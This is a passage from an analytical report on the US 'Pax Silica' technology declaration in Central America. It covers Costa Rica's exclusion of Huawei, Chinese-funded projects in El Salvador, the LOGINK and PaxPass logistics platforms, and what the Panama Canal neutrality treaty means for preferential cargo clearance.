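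US Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited San José in February 2025 and praised the government's stance on Chinese suppliers. The United States then revoked the visas of several Costa Rican legislators who had opposed the decree. No Pax Silica text required Costa Rica to exclude Huawei, but the visit and the revocations made clear to Costa Rican politicians that the US government wanted the company excluded.

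### Chinese gifts in El Salvador

El Salvador has had to give up the least. When Bukele visited Beijing in December 2019, China promised grants for several public works. The best-known result is the national library in the centre of San Salvador, which cost about $54 million and opened in November 2023. Work on a 50,000-seat stadium began the same month. The package also included a tourist pier at La Libertad and a plant to treat water from Lake Ilopango.

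The library and the stadium may earn China goodwill for decades, but neither gives it much control over AI technology. The water plant is closer to critical infrastructure, so it matters who runs it and who can access its control systems. A Chinese grant for construction doesn't determine either.

Ports would have been a harder case. In 2018, Chinese investors were interested in El Salvador's port of La Unión and a large economic zone around it. American officials objected, and the plan did not go ahead. In 2024, the government chose Yilport, a Turkish company, to develop La Unión and the country's main port at Acajutla, with a planned investment of about $1.6 billion.

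El Salvador does not appear to have a rule like Costa Rica's on 5G suppliers. The Declaration calls for governments to enforce their own policies, so the lack of such a rule does not breach it. But a company wanting to put a sensitive data centre in El Salvador would have to find out who made the equipment that would carry its traffic.

### LOGINK and the American alternative

The State Department offers PaxPass as an alternative to a rival platform, which is almost certainly LOGINK. The department does not mention Beijing, according to AFP's report in Malay Mail, but its wording closely matches LOGINK's full name, the National Transportation and Logistics Public Information Platform.

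LOGINK lets ports, carriers and freight companies exchange data about ships and cargo in a common format. A small freight company can use it to follow a container without paying for its own connection to every port. LOGINK began in 2007 as a project in Zhejiang province, and China's transport ministry later expanded it nationally and abroad. In 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted at least 24 ports outside China that had agreements with LOGINK.

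The Commission worried about what the Chinese government could learn from shipping data. A single record reveals little, but millions could show which factories supply an American company, when it is running short of a component, or how the US military moves equipment on commercial ships. Beijing could use the information about companies to help Chinese competitors or choose where an export ban would hurt most. Congress has since restricted Pentagon contracts with companies that share data with LOGINK.

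The concern about LOGINK is mainly that the Chinese government has access to its data and could misuse it. Public examples of the government using LOGINK for coercion are lacking. There is also no public evidence that Panama's ports adopted LOGINK, so PaxPass would be more likely to pre-empt a rival there than to replace one.

PaxPass would collect much of the same information, along with photographs and risk scores that would be even more useful to a hostile government. American law gives companies more ways to challenge their government than Chinese law does, but a Panamanian warehouse operator would need to know that it could use them too.

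### The argument over dependence

Helberg argues for Pax Silica on the grounds that countries should not rely on suppliers who can use that reliance against them. Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency* quotes "we say no to weaponised dependency". China has given small countries reasons to take this seriously. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Lithuanian exports to China collapsed as goods stopped clearing Chinese customs. After Panama annulled the port contract, Beijing warned that the country would pay a "heavy price".

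Beijing replies that Washington is dividing the world into blocs. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive circles, according to 凤凰网. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make companies lose their markets.

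The point about costs is fair, because Huawei has often been the cheapest bidder for phone networks, and a country that excludes it will probably pay more or wait longer for coverage. China's argument about openness is less convincing, since it restricts its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components.

In Central America, the greater worry is exchanging one dependence for another. A government that turns away Chinese operators and suppliers will rely more on American approval, and Washington has recently pressured its friends too. It threatened to take the canal from Panama and revoked the visas of elected legislators in Costa Rica. According to 凤凰网, some EU governments have a milder version of this concern, fearing that the San Francisco rules are broad enough to limit their freedom to set technology policy.

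Countries this small can hardly refuse both the United States and China, but they can avoid giving either an exclusive position. Panama did this on a small scale when it replaced one port operator with two. To do the same with PaxPass, it would need a licence to keep using the software after the US money ends, a copy of the data in Panama, and formats that let another company take over.

### What the canal's neutrality covers

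The neutrality treaty that Panama and the United States signed in 1977 also requires Panama to keep the canal open to peaceful transit by ships of all nations on equal terms, in peace and in war. Other states can join a protocol agreeing to respect this arrangement, and about 40 had done so by June 2026, according to Aizprua (2026), in *Panamá invita a Trinidad y Tobago, Haití y a Eslovaquia a adherirse*.

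The treaty forbids discrimination in the conditions and charges of transit for ships passing through the canal. The Fast Lane covers customs clearance for goods, and containers that stay aboard normally don't clear Panamanian customs. If two ships unload servers at Balboa, customs might release one shipment in an hour because its owner is on the registry and the other in two days. The second owner may have a complaint under trade rules, but the difference in clearance times doesn't affect either ship's passage through the canal.

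Priority for a ship would be different, because giving a vessel an earlier slot for carrying cargo approved by PaxPass would change the conditions of transit. The canal authority already auctions some slots and sets priorities among vessels, so equal treatment doesn't require all ships to wait in one queue, but those arrangements are open to ships of any nationality. A priority available only to shippers from Pax Silica countries would be very hard to defend. It would be easier to defend one that any shipper could earn by passing the same checks.

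The treaty's one explicit preference entitles American and Panamanian warships to pass through the canal expeditiously. It has no similar clause for trusted cargo, which suggests that the two governments would have to amend the treaty to add one.

The State Department expects PaxPass to exchange data with the canal authority as well as customs. If a bad PaxPass risk score led the authority to hold a Chinese ship outside the locks while similar ships went ahead, Panama would have to show that it had a reason unrelated to the ship's nationality. The simplest safeguard would be to let the authority send data to PaxPass but not use the scores to decide which ship goes next.
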